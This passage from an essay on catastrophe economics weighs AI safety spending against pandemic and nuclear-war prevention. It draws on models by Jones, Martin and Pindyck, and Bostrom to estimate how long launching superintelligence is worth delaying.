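### What the model leaves out

The pandemic figure covers only the risk of a germ that kills everyone. COVID-19 killed about 0.4% of Americans, so if a pandemic like it comes once a century, it adds about 0.04 percentage points to an American's chance of dying in the next ten years. The model also omits the economic loss, because income in its equation doesn't depend on whether disaster strikes.

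Nuclear war isn't in the model either. If a full-scale war would kill 5 billion people, Ord's figures give the average person about a 0.31% chance of dying in one within ten years. The equation would therefore justify spending about as much to prevent nuclear war as to prevent engineered pandemics.

Jones says that competing dangers such as nuclear war and asteroids can be included through β, the factor that discounts the future. Someone who may die in a nuclear war anyway gains a little less from surviving AI. Growiec and Prettner (2025) focus on this effect in *The Paradox of Doom*. They find that the risk of human extinction makes people more impatient, so a greater threat weakens the incentive to invest in avoiding it. They offer this as one reason why humanity spends so little on preventing pandemics and AI disasters. The effect is tiny at the risks used here, since a 0.3% chance of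 dying some other way lowers the value of surviving AI by about 0.3%.

Some measures lower more than one of the risks. Jones describes two AI disasters, a superintelligence that people can't control and a person using AI to design a lethal virus. His equation has only one risk, so separate budgets for AI and pandemics would both include the cost of the same air sterilisers.

### Ranking one danger at a time

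Working out the budgets separately is a mistake for a more general reason. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) showed that the value of averting one catastrophe depends on which others a society faces and which of them it averts. Even if averting each catastrophe would be worth the cost on its own, averting all of them may not be, and the best ones to avert may not be those with the highest benefit-cost ratios.

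Their simplest example has two dates and two disasters. Consumption is 1 today, and each disaster is certain to halve future consumption unless people avert it. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption at each date. Welfare is the sum of −1/c over the two dates, where c is consumption, so a number closer to zero is better.

| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
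| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

People facing both disasters would give up as much as 40% of consumption to avert either one, so each passes a cost-benefit test if averting it costs 35%. But averting only one is better than averting both. After paying to avert the first, people would be poorer today, so giving up another 35% would hurt them more. They would also be better off later than if both disasters had struck, so the second would hurt them less. They would therefore give up only 33% of what is left to avert it, which is less than the 35% it costs.

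If there had been only one disaster, people would also have given up at most 33% to avert it, but averting it would not have been worthwhile. The second danger makes it worth averting one of the two. This is the opposite of Growiec and Prettner's effect, because a background risk of poverty makes each remaining dollar in the future more valuable, while a background risk of extinction makes that future less likely to arrive.

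Dealing with the worst danger first and then considering the next can also fail. In another example from Martin and Pindyck, averting disaster A is worth half of consumption and costs a third, while averting B or C is worth 37.5% and costs 20% each. A society that could avert only one should choose A, and averting all three would be better still, but the best choice is to avert B and C and accept A.

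"Averting Catastrophes" applies its method to seven dangers, including a very deadly virus, nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism but not AI, using inputs it calls speculative. At a moderate aversion to risk, averting bioterrorism was worth 4.7% of consumption and cost 3%, and it belonged in the best set of dangers to avert, along with the virus and nuclear terrorism. At a higher aversion, its value rose to 7.9% and its cost stayed the same, but it dropped out of the set because averting the virus and a climate catastrophe had become so much more important. The method can also treat two dangers as one when a single policy stops both. The combined danger is as frequent as the two together, and the policy's cost counts once.

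In Jones's equation, spending on one risk also reduces the spending justified on the other. As published, the equation justifies spending 2.7% of GDP on pandemic prevention when pandemics are the only danger. If people already spend 15.8% on AI safety, each dollar they have left is worth about 40% more to them, so the first dollar spent on pandemic prevention returns 90 cents instead of $1.27, and the best pandemic budget falls to zero. With the more effective pandemic spending (both shares at 80%), the best combination is about 14% for AI and 7% for pandemics, compared with 15.8% and 8.5% when each risk is considered separately.

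The interaction weakens as spending falls. Martin and Pindyck find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works when projects are small next to the economy and there aren't too many of them. The American programme for all three fields would cost about $320 billion over ten years, or 0.1% of GDP a year, with benefits of well under 1%. At that size, paying for AI safety has almost no effect on what pandemic prevention is worth, so a government can rank the fields separately.

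## What people alive today stand to gain from advanced AI

The calculations so far include only the harm AI might do, but MacAskill pointed out that it may also greatly benefit people alive today. If advanced AI would cure diseases or slow ageing, then delaying it would mean that some people die whom it would have saved.

Pandemic prevention and nuclear risk reduction rarely delay medical advances. Stockpiling masks or monitoring wastewater doesn't delay cures, although strict limits on research with dangerous viruses might slow some vaccines.

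### Faster growth and longer lives

Before he worked on safety spending, Jones asked whether people should use such AI at all. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he weighs the risk of extinction against faster economic growth. The figures used here come from the 2023 working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma*.

In Jones's simpler model, each year of using AI makes everyone 10% richer but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. If the risk is 2% a year, it is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and they should never start.

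As people get richer, they have more to lose, so at some point they should stop using the AI. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a one in three risk of extinction. If a dollar is worth four times as much to that person, people should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have run a 4% risk of extinction.

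Jones then supposes that the whole risk comes at once, when people first deploy the AI. In this scenario, AI raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year and either leaves the death rate at 1% a year or halves it. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| Value of a dollar to someone with half the income | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
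| About twice as much | 35% | 57% |
| Four times as much | 4.9% | 29% |
| Eight times as much | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth would raise the 4.9% only to 7.1%, because there is a limit to how good money can make a life. Longer lives can justify a larger risk, because a lower death rate and a risk of extinction both affect the chance of being alive. Jones discounts later years at 1% a year. With a 1% chance of dying each year, a person's future is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years of life today. If the chance of dying halves, it is worth 1/0.015 = 67 years. Going from 50 to 67 justifies a 25% risk of losing everything, which accounts for most of the right-hand column.

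His totals include people born later. But births affect his equations only by offsetting part of the discount rate, so the same figures hold for people alive today who discount their later years at 1%.

If AI carries Ord's 10% risk and every such catastrophe kills everyone, then in the lower two rows of the table the risk is not worth taking for growth alone, but it is worth taking if AI also halves the death rate. So the case for taking the risk depends mostly on AI's medical benefits.

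### How long to wait

Jones notes that it may be better to wait until the risk falls. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) estimates how long to wait, counting only people alive today. He likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If the launch goes well, medicine lowers everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. On a choice between launching now and never launching, people can expect longer lives from launching as long as

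(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom's main results concern waiting. In his model, safety work lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying of ordinary causes. To a close approximation, his formula says that another year's wait is worthwhile if

fall in extinction risk > share of people who die that year × chance that the launch succeeds

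Suppose launching advanced AI now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and safety work removes a tenth of that risk each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But in the model, 2.5% of people die each year, and an immediate launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so waiting also lowers the average person's chance of survival by 2 points. The gain and the loss are nearly equal, and the best delay is only eight months.

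| Share of the risk that safety work removes each year | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of 14.3 years in the top right cell, but a commenter on the online version found that his formula gives 31.4. Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and safety work reduces it at a moderate pace. If the work goes very slowly, waiting achieves little, and if it goes very fast, a short wait is enough.

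Discounting future years in some cases lengthens the best delay before launching advanced AI, because it reduces the value of living for centuries. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, a 3% discount rate raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also much better than life now, discounting can instead shorten the delay, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

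Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then test the system itself. In one version of the model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause at that stage usually lasts between a few months and a few years. It can also be better to reach that stage sooner and then pause, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

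These waits are probably too short, because too many people in the model die early. If people have 40 years left on average and face a constant risk of death, 2.5% of them die every year. But Bostrom puts actual deaths at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.76% of humanity. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, so a short delay would lead to about a third as many deaths as his model implies.

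The next table shows the best delay when safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year. The last row uses the real death rate, which rises to about 0.9% in the mid-2030s as people alive today age.

| Assumptions | 10% risk at the start | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's | none | 8 months |
| Success adds only 20 years of life | 4 years | 11 years |
| Real death rate | 4 years | 9 years |

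Either change lengthens the delay from months to years. Bostrom's broad point still holds, since nobody in the table should wait forever. But his figures give little support to hurrying at the risk levels that Ord and many AI researchers accept.

### The price of a year's delay

The real number of deaths also gives a rough price for delay that doesn't depend on his model. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If advanced AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a one-year delay costs 60 million lives. To make up for that, the delay has to lower the risk of extinction by

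60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7 percentage points

If AI would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths that occur during the delay, the delay results in 6 million deaths, and cutting the risk by 0.07 percentage points is enough to offset them.

These figures are based on lives. If AI cured diseases without slowing ageing, the people it saved would mostly be old and might gain 15 years each, while the average victim of extinction today would lose 48. Measured in life-years, the two break-even cuts fall to about 0.23 and 0.02 points. If AI stopped ageing, an 80-year-old would have as many years to gain as anyone else, and the break-even cut would be 0.7 points again.

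A delay also postpones economic growth. Jones's middle case assumes that a dollar is worth four times as much to someone with half the income. His equations then imply that a year without faster growth is as bad as an extra 0.19 percentage points of extinction risk. They imply that losing both the faster growth and the lower death rate for a year is as bad as 0.64 points, close to the figure from counting deaths.

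People would face other dangers while they waited for superintelligence, and Bostrom hopes it would help against those too. By Ord's figures, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together cause about 5 million expected deaths a year. That adds little to a toll of 60 million deaths a year, but it nearly doubles a toll of 6 million.

Whether a year's delay can lower the risk enough depends on how large the risk is. The next table uses the estimates from earlier sections, including Ord's estimate on the assumption that every AI catastrophe kills everyone.

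| Extinction risk from AI | Share of the risk a one-year delay must remove if AI would prevent all deaths | If it would prevent a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | More than all of it | 19% |
| 3% (experts) | 24% | 2.4% |
| 10% (Ord) | 7% | 0.7% |

People who accept the superforecasters' figure and expect AI to end disease should oppose any delay, because even eliminating the risk would not be worth 60 million lives. But those who accept Ord's figure and expect only modest medical gains should welcome a delay even if it reduces the risk only slightly.

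### Safety research and slowing down

For people alive today, it matters how a project lowers the risk from AI. Research on making systems do what people intend keeps its full value if it doesn't slow their development. If a project works by slowing AI down, its benefits to people alive today are smaller by what they lose from the delay.

Ord estimates a 10% existential risk from AI. Removing 1% of that risk would save 8.2 million lives in expectation. If advanced AI would prevent all deaths, 5 million people would die for each month it is delayed. If it would prevent a tenth of deaths, each month of delay would lead to half a million. The table compares these figures with the expected lives saved by removing 1% of Ord's estimated risk from engineered pandemics.

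| Project | Net lives saved if AI would prevent all deaths | If it would prevent a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 1% of AI risk, no delay | 8.2 million | 8.2 million |
| Same, with one month's delay | 3.2 million | 7.7 million |
| Same, with two months' delay | −1.8 million | 7.2 million |
| Removes 1% of engineered pandemic risk | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

If the projects cost the same, the AI project ranks below the pandemic one once it delays advanced AI by more than about five weeks in the first case, or almost a year in the second. An AI safety budget spent mostly on research can therefore rank above pandemic prevention, even when a campaign for a long pause that reduces risk by the same amount ranks below it.

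Delay should be measured by how much later the cures arrive, which may be much less than the delay to any one company. If a developer holds back a model for six months of testing while its rivals carry on, patients may lose very little. During a pause on building more powerful systems, medical researchers could keep using existing ones, so only the cures that need better systems would have to wait.

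Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or computing power might build up during the pause and make progress more sudden when it ended. The resulting deaths would add to those caused by delayed cures. He also warns that a temporary pause might become permanent.

Safety research may also lose a little of its value. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, argues that developers who care only about their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be best for humanity. Safer methods might lead them to launch sooner, instead of launching at the same time with less risk. People alive today would still gain because they would get the cures earlier, but the risk of extinction would fall by less than the research made possible.

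The prospect of longer lives also affects the comparison with pandemics. AI ranked above pandemics on the superforecasters' figures when losses were counted in life-years, mainly because that measure gave little weight to the deaths of old people. But if AI stopped ageing in the 2030s, an 80-year-old who died in a pandemic in 2030 would have lost the chance to live for centuries. The number of lives lost would then be a better measure than years lost at today's life expectancy, and AI and pandemics ranked about equally on that measure.

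### Doubtful cures

The 1,400 years is an assumption, and Bostrom told a commenter that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate the point. He doubts that systems just short of general AI would quickly lower death rates, because new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. A superintelligence would face at least some of the same obstacles.

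Several commenters asked who would get the treatments. Bostrom's calculations apply the longer lifespan to everyone, but rich people or rich countries might get the treatments much sooner. Many families still lack bed nets, even though the nets are cheap and decades old. Unequal access is a good reason to give more weight to the assumption that AI would prevent a tenth of deaths than to the assumption that it would prevent all of them, at least for the first years.

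Medicine could also improve without superintelligence. Commenters suggested longevity research and cryonics (preserving bodies at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later). Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait, but thought that longevity research had moved slowly and that few people wanted cryonics. In one version of his model with a 50% risk, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years if people already have the low death rate he expects from superintelligence.

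People who survive the launch of a misaligned superintelligence may not live well. Bostrom suggests that people could accept a chance of misalignment even higher than his 97%, since such a system might not kill everyone, but this holds only if life under it is worth living. One commenter expected many near misses to leave large numbers of people in inescapable servitude, which could be worse for them than death. Someone who thinks permanent subjection is half as bad as death should add half the chance of that outcome to the risk of extinction before deciding how long to wait.

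### The old and the young

Young people have much more reason than old people to accept a delay in advanced AI for the sake of safety. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying this year, while an 80-year-old has roughly a 5% chance. If both care only about themselves and expect AI to stop ageing, the 20-year-old should want another year's delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.07 percentage points, while the 80-year-old should want it only if it lowers the risk by nearly 5 points.

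Half of the world's people are younger than about 31, so most people would prefer a longer delay in launching advanced AI than a calculation based on the average death rate suggests. But the minority who lose most from waiting, the old and the sick, would lose almost everything. Bostrom therefore argues that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favor an earlier launch.

He considers the opposite view, that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. That view would favour long delays, since the young would have the most to lose. But he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

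Concern for relatives probably doesn't settle whether to hurry AI, since grandparents worry about their grandchildren and people with old parents worry about their parents. Not all older people want to hurry, either. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, discusses Bostrom's paper in *full speed ahead* and calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent, partly because he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

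### Caring about more than the living

Bostrom doesn't claim that only living people matter, and says that his analysis alone supports no particular policy. Jan Kulveit objected in the comments that living people want more than long and healthy lives. For example, they want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. A person-affecting view can therefore include these interests, but Bostrom's sums of life-years leave most of them out.

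Another commenter argued that societies don't hold such views either. Governments plan for climate change decades ahead and expect nuclear waste to stay buried for centuries, and almost any politician would regard universal infertility as a disaster even if everyone alive lived happily. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on current citizens than on the distant future, and often leave debts to later generations. Both points are correct. Voters may care too little about future generations to pay much for them, yet enough to refuse longer lives that come with a large risk of extinction.

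A third objection concerned the 97% limit. Bostrom's arithmetic treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of a random 97% of people, so it implies that killing 97% of humanity would be worthwhile if the rest could then live for 1,400 years, a trade hardly anyone would accept. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that people might reasonably treat deliberate killing differently from a risk that comes with technological progress.

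The commenter who corrected Bostrom's table also tested how far the results depend on ignoring future people. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's best delay of eight months gives people alive today a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for later generations, they would still expect 1,008 years and would wait 11 years instead of eight months. In every case in the table, the same sacrifice led to a delay of at least four years.
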